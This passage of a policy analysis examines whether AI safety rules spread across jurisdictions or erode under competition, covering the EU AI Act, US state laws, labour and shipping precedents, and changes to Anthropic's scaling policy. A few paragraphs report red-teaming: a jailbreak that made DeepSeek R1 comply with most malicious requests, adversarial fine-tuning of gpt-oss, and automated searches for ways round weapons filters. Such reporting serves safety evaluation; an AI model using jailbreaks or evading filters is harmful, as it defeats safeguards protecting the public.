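Most delays did not keep Europeans from the best models for long. The UK always had immediate access to the top-ranked model. The EU waited for a top-ranked model only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day. GovAI found no delays of publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Some models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.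 GovAI suggests that American security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

The study shows that companies sometimes release a model later in some markets than in others, but not whether the products differ once the model is available in both. Suppose a company launches a chatbot in the United States in March, spends ten weeks building a control that EU rules require to let users keep their conversations out of training, and launches in the EU in May. If it then gives Americans the control too, the European rule has spread; otherwise, the products still differ. GovAI's data would record the same ten-week delay in either case.

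A simultaneous launch is just as ambiguous. The company may have built the whole product to European standards, or it may have switched on a few settings for European users. It may also have decided that the regulator was unlikely to object. GovAI thinks the decline in delays could reflect better-organised compliance departments and clearer guidance from regulators. Both would make compliance cheaper without extending European standards to products sold elsewhere.

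All four companies are large American developers, so the figures are weak evidence about the low tier. Meta is a partial exception because it has published the weights of many of its models. In 2024 its licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, but Meta couldn't stop anyone from copying the files.

### What it means when a company cites the AI Act

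The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined a much wider group of 2,973 companies from all industries, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the foundation described the results as evidence of a Brussels effect, because 47% of the companies that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU.

The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies. Of all the companies in the sample, only 13%, or about 390, had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those referred to the Act. Around 96 of the companies that referred to it were based outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample. American companies made up 35% of this non-EU group, or roughly 34, and more than half of those were in information technology.

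Hajdari also writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The location of a company's headquarters doesn't settle that, because the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU, according to the same article. An American software company with customers in Germany may therefore cite the Act because it has to comply. This would count as spread only if the company applied the Act's requirements to products or customers that the law doesn't cover, and a citation doesn't show whether it does.

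A legal department can also add a sentence about the Act to an annual report without anyone running a new test. Hajdari's figures cover one period, so they can't show whether the companies behaved differently before they mentioned the Act. Companies that already took AI governance seriously may also be the most likely to mention the Act.

The foundation's other figures suggest that companies did less in practice than on paper. Companies that cited the Act usually had an AI strategy and board oversight, and those outside the EU did better on both than those inside it. But only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy that required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how the review would operate. Even among companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI might harm employees' rights.

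The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* presents the foundation's findings as a sign of the Act's growing influence, but concedes that mentions in company policies are not the real test. It adds that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only the services they offered in Europe. Comparing the same company's practices inside and outside the EU, before and after a rule took effect, would give better evidence, as Ito and colleagues did with cars.

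### The code, the delay and the first enforcement powers

Signing the EU's code of practice commits a developer to more than a citation does, because the code lists specific measures. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta and the large Chinese developers did not. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the American developers signed in the hope of keeping access to the European market, which is the mechanism Bradford described.

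The leading signatories probably didn't learn much about safety testing from the code, since they already had safety frameworks. The code may be more useful in keeping them from weakening their safety practices. A company can rewrite its own framework when a competitor releases a model without safeguards, but a signatory that abandons the code's measures loses its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act.

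The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the law. In May 2026 its negotiators agreed on amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that delay the rules for "high-risk" uses such as education and biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into physical products will apply from August 2028. The newsletter AI Central explains that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected some of these high-risk rules to spread, and most of those forecasts can't be tested yet because of the delay. The delay also weakens the EU's example for now, since foreign governments can't learn much from rules that haven't taken effect.

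The EU kept its timetable for the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and ask for access to their models. It had taken no action against any company by the end of August, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*. These powers matter for assurance because they let a public body check a developer's statements instead of relying on them.

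New transparency rules took effect on the same day, and companies have responded. Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act, and that it would offer a tool to detect the mark. Google and Meta also said they would adopt watermarking tools. OpenAI publishes summaries of the data it trains on.

Once a summary is published, Americans can read it as easily as Europeans can. A watermark is less certain to spread, because a developer adds it while the model is writing and could do so only for users in Europe. But the Act can also apply when people in the EU use the output of a system based elsewhere, so a developer that can't predict where its customers' text will end up may find it simpler to mark everything. Axios doesn't report whether Anthropic will use the watermark worldwide. Amy Worley, a data protection officer, told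 Axios that the notices the Act requires had already spread, but she gave no figures.

### State laws that copy each other

The clearest copying between AI laws has happened inside the United States. California's SB 53 came first. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, RAISE, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Both laws now use the same revenue threshold and rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Illinois then followed the same pattern and added an annual outside audit.

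The copies have so far been at least as strict as the original, which fits the California effect better than a race to the bottom. A developer operating in all three states will probably follow the shortest deadline and the audit requirement across its whole business, because an incident or safety framework usually concerns the model itself, not its users in one state.

It is harder to say how much the states took from Europe. The EU's law is older and also uses a computing-power threshold, but sets it at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. None of the three state laws covers the EU's long list of high-risk uses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares these approaches in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The paper finds a broad consensus but continuing disagreement about definitions and scope, and describes a "complex coevolution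 between governments and companies".

That description fits the history of the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, other companies followed, and legislators in the EU, California and New York then wrote versions of the idea into codes and statutes. The careful developers' practice became the legal minimum, but that minimum applies mainly to those same developers. Copying has spread the rules to more jurisdictions, but not far into the low-assurance tier.

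### Which requirements travelled

Requirements spread best when they changed a design that a company used in several markets, as with catalytic converters, more efficient engines and web pages with fewer trackers. Companies could more easily limit changes to Europe when the changes involved launch dates or rights that each user had to claim. Rules that would have forced companies to give up a profitable product, such as California's target for electric cars, met enough resistance that Congress repealed them.

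The results of testing an AI model's weights should carry over to other markets, as a shared car design does, but buyers outside the EU benefit from the assurance only if they can see the evidence. Companies that sign the EU's code send a detailed safety report on each model to the AI Office and don't have to publish it in full. A hospital in Ohio may therefore be using a model tested to European standards with no way to confirm it. Safety filters and customer vetting are more like the privacy rights that users had to claim, and companies could apply them only in the EU.

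None of these cases shows a strict rule changing a company that sold little in the strict market. American carmakers didn't respond to Japan's subsidy, and France, which then exported few cars to the United States, blocked the American exhaust limits. The websites outside the GDPR's reach come closest, but many relied on advertising and technology companies that also did business in Europe.

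## Do lax rivals drag standards down? Studies of labour, environment and finance

Lax rules could also spread if governments relaxed their own rules to keep companies from leaving for places with laxer ones. Researchers have looked for this "race to the bottom" for decades. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed the evidence on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. In their account, a race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in rules, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves.

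They found that both conditions rarely hold. Much more often, each place's internal politics produces its own rules, and the places stay different. This resembles the pattern economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956, in which towns offer different mixes of taxes and services and people settle in the one that suits them. A town with good schools and high taxes can last for decades next to one with low taxes. The separation here is between governments instead of between sellers. Where rules did become more alike, it was usually because governments had agreed on common rules or copied each other.

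### Companies that move and governments that respond

Rules do affect where some companies locate. In *Laws of Attraction*, Rao, Yue and Ingram (2011) studied where Walmart put new stores. At the time, 22 American states had "right-to-work" laws, which let employees of a unionised company avoid joining the union or paying its dues. The study covered 3,179 places within 25 miles of a border between a state with such a law and one without. Places on the two sides were much alike apart from state policy. Walmart was more likely to propose stores on the right-to-work side and, when local people protested, more likely to open the stores it had proposed there.

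Walmart had little to fear from unions, so Rao and colleagues think it treated the laws as a sign that a state was friendly to business and unlikely to limit the size of stores. It also lost few customers by building on the laxer side of a border. When Vermont adopted policies hostile to Walmart, the company built stores just over the border in New Hampshire and New York, where Vermonters could still shop. That meets the first condition, but a race to the bottom would also require Vermont to relax its policies.

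Corporate law comes closer to meeting both. An American company can incorporate in any state without moving its offices. About two-thirds of the largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, which earns much of its revenue from their fees. In March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had left, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners and to inspect company records. Supporters said the change would help keep companies in the state.

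They also said that Delaware's courts had made such lawsuits too easy. Writing about environmental law in 1996, the legal scholar Peter Swire separated the question of whether competition loosens rules from whether looser rules are worse. A state that loosens a rule under competition can end up with better law if the old rule did more harm than good.

Banks that can easily switch regulators have sometimes moved to the stricter one. In the 1860s the US government put a 10% tax on banknotes issued by state-chartered banks, and many switched to federal charters, which generally had tougher requirements. A century later, regulators in rich countries worried that banks with little capital were undercutting more cautious ones, so they agreed the Basel Accord of 1988, which set a common capital minimum for international banks. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that most convergence came from deliberate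 agreements like this one.

### Labour: laws hold better than enforcement

The best-known evidence of a downward pull is *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), which covers 135 countries over 17 years. It uses a score for workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike, based on 37 kinds of violation, with more weight on the serious ones. The paper tests whether each country's score in each year moved with the average score of all other countries, weighted towards larger economies.

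In Davies and Vadlamannati's 2011 draft, which covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, a one-point fall in every other country's labour standards score went with a 0.41-point fall at home. Countries also react to each other's reactions, so a shock that first cut every score by one point would lower each score by about 1.7 points in total that year (1 + 0.41 + 0.41² + …).

The draft also splits the countries by whether their standards are weaker or stronger than the median. The figures below are for a typical fall (one standard deviation) in the other countries' scores.

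| Who responds to whom | Fall in overall score | Fall in enforcement score |
|---|---|---|
| All countries to all others | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Weak-standard countries to each other | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Strong-standard countries to each other | No clear fall | 0.8% |
| Strong-standard countries to weak ones | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Weak-standard countries to strong ones | No clear fall | No clear fall |

Written laws showed no clear response, either in the full sample or among the weak-standard countries. Laws and enforcement both got worse over the period, and enforcement worsened faster. But countries seem to have competed mainly through enforcement, perhaps because weakening a law attracts criticism from abroad.

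The last two rows are the closest this research comes to a test of the two tiers. The weak-standard countries mostly lowered each other's standards. They had a small effect on the stronger group, which is evidence of mild erosion, and the stronger group had no visible effect on them.

These results depend on debatable choices. The method shows that scores moved together, which would also happen in a race to the top. Davies and Vadlamannati call it a race to the bottom because scores were falling over the period. When they allowed for whatever affected all countries in a given year, the relationship became strongly negative. They argue that this reversal is a by-product of how they calculated the averages. They may be right, but a result that changes sign so easily needs support from other studies.

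In a later study, *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) found no sign that countries treated workers worse when their competitors did, or that competition had kept countries from improving. They identified each country's competitors by what countries exported and how much, so a country that sells timber isn't a close competitor of one that sells steel, however large its economy. They looked only at cases where competitors' treatment of workers had got worse, since a race to the bottom predicts a response to those. Both findings held in two sets of data, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

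Their study concerns competition for export sales, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, so both could be right. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In Im and McLaren's (2021) model, stronger labour rights can only deter foreign investors, but globalisation could still push rights up or down, because stronger rights also transfer income from the remaining foreign companies to local workers. Their preliminary data showed no strong effect in either direction.

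Export customers may matter more than competitors. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) used the same underlying scores to compare 90 developing countries with their export markets from 1986 to 2002. When the average labour-law score in those markets was one point higher, the exporter's own score was about 0.3 points higher three years later. A country's overall level of trade made no clear difference.

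The effect on enforcement was less than half as large. It appeared only after three years and disappeared when the researchers controlled for either shared colonial history and membership of international organisations, or changes common to all countries. So exporters copied their customers' laws but did not reliably copy their factory practices.

In principle the effect can go both ways. A sizeable minority of the countries sold mostly to markets with weaker standards than their own. Greenhill and colleagues doubt that many of these countries weakened their laws to match, since governments rarely repeal workers' rights. They think it more plausible that an exporting country under pressure stops enforcing the laws it has.

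A trade deal between the United States and Cambodia shows that a customer can influence enforcement too. From 1999 to 2004, Cambodia could sell more clothing in the United States if it enforced its own labour laws. For assurance, the American government tied this access to the findings of International Labour Organization monitors, who inspected the factories. Clothing and textiles made up 80% of Cambodia's export earnings. Compliance was imperfect, but studies found that workers' rights were fairly well protected.

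### Pollution: the same law, enforced differently

American environmental law keeps rule-making and enforcement unusually separate. Congress and federal agencies set national minimum standards, and states do much of the enforcing. A state that wants to attract a factory can therefore inspect less often without changing the standards.

If states were racing to the bottom, those stricter than their competitors would relax enforcement, but laxer ones would not tighten it. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) looked for this pattern in how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the ones they competed with for investment, but they did not follow this pattern. In a related paper, Konisky found that states more exposed to competition were no more likely to race to the bottom, but found modest evidence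 that states with smaller economies followed their competitors more.

*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, used more data, covering 35 years of enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. It found the lopsided pattern that Konisky's earlier study had not. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, had already found that states adjusted their enforcement of mining rules in response to their regional competitors. Konisky's earlier study didn't cover mining, so the choice of industry may explain some of the difference.

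Officials' attitudes suggest that the second condition is at least partly met. Konisky's *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports a survey in which state environmental managers were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. This sensitivity falls short of a deliberate attempt to attract factories, but it could still lead to fewer inspections.

Written rules have weakened in one respect. Many states have passed laws that forbid their own agencies to set pollution standards stricter than the federal minimum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws to spread. A weak federal AI law that overrode state laws would likewise prevent every state from setting stricter rules.

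### Ships that can change flags

A race to lower standards should start easily in merchant shipping. Every ship is registered in a country whose law governs safety on board and the treatment of the crew. The owner can switch to another country's registry with some paperwork and a fee, without changing the ship's route. Open registries accept ships with foreign owners. Panama's grew in the 1920s, when some American owners used it to escape Prohibition and higher labour costs, and Liberia opened one in 1948. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. They earn fees from each ship, so they have a reason to keep owners happy.

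In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled its entire cargo of oil. European governments could inspect ships in their ports, even though they couldn't change Liberian law. In 1982 fourteen of them agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and other regions later set up similar systems. Inspectors check foreign ships against international safety and pollution treaties, even if the ships' own countries never signed them. They can hold a ship in port until the owner fixes serious faults, and can ban ships they have repeatedly detained. They also rank countries by how often their ships fail, and inspect ships from badly ranked countries more often.

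Port inspections made it expensive to register a ship with a lax country. Suppose a tanker earns $40,000 a day and a lax registry saves its owner $50,000 a year. A two-day detention would cost the owner $80,000, more than the year's savings. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found in her 2006 book *Flagging Standards* that under this pressure the large open registries raised their standards, though not to the level of the strictest countries. She also found that some newer registries competed by keeping their standards low.

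The inspections set a minimum standard because most ships have to visit strict ports, whichever flag they fly. Ships that can avoid those ports can escape the standard, and the "shadow fleet" does this on a large scale. In December 2022, Western governments barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a fixed price. Traders bought hundreds of mostly old tankers to carry the oil to buyers such as India and China, and often used small registries or false flags.

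Insurance had been a second check on ships. Twelve mutual insurers cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims for damage to others, and they set conditions for the ships they insure. Many shadow tankers are insured by little-known firms that might be unable to pay for a large spill. By the end of 2025 the EU had banned nearly 600 of these ships from its ports, but the ban has little effect on ships that had no plans to call there.

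Coastal countries still bear the risk. In December 2024 Finnish authorities boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, because they suspected its anchor had cut a power cable to Estonia. Inspectors then found 32 faults and detained the ship. A Finnish court dismissed the criminal case in October 2025 because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters.

The shadow fleet grew because of sanctions, so it isn't evidence that ordinary safety inspections drive owners away. It also hasn't clearly lowered standards at the large registries. Under American pressure, Panama removed sanctioned ships from its register, and in 2025 it stopped accepting tankers more than 15 years old. In this case, the growth of a worse tier led part of the better one to tighten its rules.

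### What can move in AI

AI developers would gain little by moving their head offices, because the EU's AI Act and New York's law both apply wherever the developer is based. Even so, OpenAI warned in August 2024 that a California bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He said his main reason was that it regulated models by their size instead of how people would use them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left out the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

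Users can move more easily. A company that reaches a model through a programming interface can sometimes switch to another in a day, though DoorDash estimated that a switch would take six months. But a German bank that changes to a Chinese model remains in Germany and must still obey EU law. Its switch puts pressure on the developer that lost the sale, and only indirectly on the government.

Downloaded weights move more easily than ships, since a copy costs almost nothing and needs no registration. The closest equivalent to ports is the companies that host open-weight models for business customers, but people who run the weights on their own computers don't need those companies. A file on a private server is also harder to detect than a shadow tanker, which coastguards can see.

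### Governments that name competition

Governments have openly cited competition as a reason to relax AI rules. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and his administration's action plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, again citing competition with rival countries. The European Commission presented the AI Omnibus partly as a way to make European companies more competitive, although the missing technical standards were also a good reason to delay the high-risk rules.

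These statements don't quite meet Carruthers and Lamoreaux's second condition, because American officials fear that Chinese developers will build better models or win more users, not that OpenAI will move to Beijing. A race could still start. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that governments may cut labour standards because they believe it attracts investment, even if it doesn't. Governments could similarly weaken AI safety rules if they believe the rules will make them lose the lead. Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence of cause, though, because the Trump administration opposed many kinds of regulation and AI companies lobbied for lighter rules.

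American states have behaved differently from the federal government. In *The Race to the Middle*, the legal scholar William Magnuson argues that states often drift towards similar, moderate rules because companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules are more useful to everyone, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention. New York fits this argument well. It brought its RAISE Act close to California's law, and the governor signed it in the same month as Trump's order against state laws. The audit requirement in Illinois shows that these moderate rules can also become stricter.

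If AI follows the pattern seen in labour and pollution regulation, competition will weaken enforcement more than it weakens the written laws. The EU's AI Office could keep every power it gained in August 2026 but seldom ask to examine a model. California and New York could collect safety frameworks without checking whether developers follow them. Counting such checks each year would reveal a decline that reading the laws would not.

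## What AI developers did as less guarded rivals caught up

Most AI safety practices began as company policies before any law required them, so developers' policies are the most direct evidence of how the tiers affect each other. From 2023 to 2025, a growing number of large developers published safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first one, withdrew its strongest promise and cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason.

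### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both, and adds that some companies later built filters similar to its own against biological weapons work. The policy probably deserves part of the credit, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea of such frameworks, and the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

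Governments also set the next deadline at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had yet to publish one. GovAI had counted thirteen in October, and Williams and Freund counted twelve in early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The number had more or less stopped growing by the time California's law required frameworks from the largest developers.

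METR also recorded what each of the twelve contained.

| Part of the framework | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| Protection of the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Danger thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
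| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Every company's framework promised some safeguards and oversight, but a third of the frameworks left out one of the most demanding parts, a statement of when the company would stop developing a model.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Meta and Nvidia, which both release open-weight models, also had frameworks. Meta's framework had every part in the table, but Nvidia's had no danger thresholds and no conditions for halting a release. That is a serious gap for a developer that can't withdraw a model after release.

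Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what an attacker could do with them by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" danger threshold. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used both comparisons in deciding to release gpt-oss. The low-assurance tier therefore helped to justify adding another open-weight model, although the comparison with o3 was enough under OpenAI's own threshold.

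None of METR's twelve companies was Chinese, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. Chinese developers had still adopted some of the high tier's practices. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments that covered testing models by attacking them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which releases open-weight models, published a framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, that set danger thresholds.

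DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. The company judged R1 about as safe as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filter DeepSeek ran on its own service. People who download the weights have to add a filter themselves.

CAISI reported worse results that same month. When its testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) on a later version of R1, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Part of the difference arises because CAISI compared R1 with newer American models than DeepSeek did.

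American and British government testers examined Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026, and the findings described earlier concerned its cybersecurity abilities. Tests like these give buyers and governments evidence that the developer has not supplied. They raise the assurance of an open-weight model, but they count as a spread of safety norms only if the developer starts running such tests itself.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

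Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if the company's safeguards could not keep up. The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats the argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

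Anthropic also gave reasons that would apply even if it had no competitors. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the planned safeguards may also be impossible for any company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

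Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons work. According to Williams and Freund, the changes weakened its promises about future models. For instance, protecting model weights from theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had also promised to make a detailed case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It now only recommends that developers make such a case, and at a higher level of capability.

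Anthropic's promises depended partly on other developers' behaviour from the start, and each rewrite of its policy made them depend on it more. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this into the exception for competitors described earlier, but strong safeguards were still the default. Since 2026 the default has been weaker safeguards, and Anthropic promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead.

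This is good evidence that competition can weaken a careful developer's promises, but only partial evidence of erosion, because Anthropic did not remove a safeguard that was in use. Its argument is also about other frontier developers in general, whether or not they release their weights, and does not single out the low tier.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks were unacceptable. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, and might have pushed governments to act. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because keeping the promise to pause and then using the exception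 for competitors would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters. This improves testing, but Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress, so the goals restrict it less than a promise to stop would have.

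Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should campaign harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

### Three commitments about competitors

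Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
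| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay its work until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily delay |

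The last two commitments raise Anthropic's standards towards those of more careful competitors, and the first uses a lead to allow more time for safety. None of them requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

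One careless competitor can therefore change what Anthropic has to do. Suppose five competitors will soon have highly capable models, and four of them can show that theirs are safe. Anthropic doesn't have to match those four before continuing, because the commitment applies only if there is strong evidence about all five. It would still have to try to copy any better safeguard that cost no more.

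That careless competitor could be an open-weight developer. If open-weight developers were as close behind in building a highly capable model as they are on general benchmarks, Anthropic might be unable to show that no competitor would have one soon. If one of them offered no argument for its model's safety, Anthropic would not have to match its more careful competitors either. This is the most direct way the low tier could weaken Anthropic's commitments, although it depends on how the company interprets "soon".

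In a 10 November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold that its definition of "highly capable" relies on, judging by the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met that threshold. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", so it was unclear whether the commitments already applied.

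### Thresholds that rivals cannot move

Some companies measure danger against a baseline that competitors can't change. In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI asked how much more a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

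Fixed dates like these limit the slow decline in safety standards that can follow when each company compares itself with the last. A new model can still cross OpenAI's threshold however many unguarded models appear, because the threshold compares it with what existed in 2021. Meta's threshold gave less protection, because other companies' models could affect whether a new model met it.

A fixed threshold determines when a company must act, but competitors can still affect how strong its safeguards are. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes because of a rival, which should at least let outsiders see when that happens. Anthropic still said in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared had not arisen. But the rewritten policy lets Anthropic, without invoking any exception, choose weaker safeguards for future models than it once planned, so counting announced adjustments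 would miss some of the erosion.

### Evaluators see more and the public sees less

Competition has also affected how much evidence the public can see. In November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR extensive internal data and a private version of its August risk report, far more than an AAL-1 auditor would see on this subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold by then.

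According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and explain where the removals mattered. Outside checking became deeper, but the public had to take more of it on trust. The concern about competitors applies to both tiers, since an open-weight developer could learn from published research methods as easily as OpenAI could.

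Anthropic had also promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but no Chinese company, as attending the September meeting. The accord provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, so it could bring outside checks to open-weight models from Meta and Nvidia. But it is voluntary, and Basu (2026) summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

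Amodei also says recruitment helps drive the "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and that he has seen similar effects with customers and the media. These effects should be strongest among companies that compete for the same staff and customers. An open-weight laboratory in China that rarely competes with Anthropic for staff has less reason to respond.

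The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to build more powerful models, Anthropic leads others to race as well, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz reasonably takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard. He adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead the companies they turned down about how much the practice matters.

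### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and cost much less. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories, which it suspected of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic did not, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business.

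Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good" and that barring American businesses from using the Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He called instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

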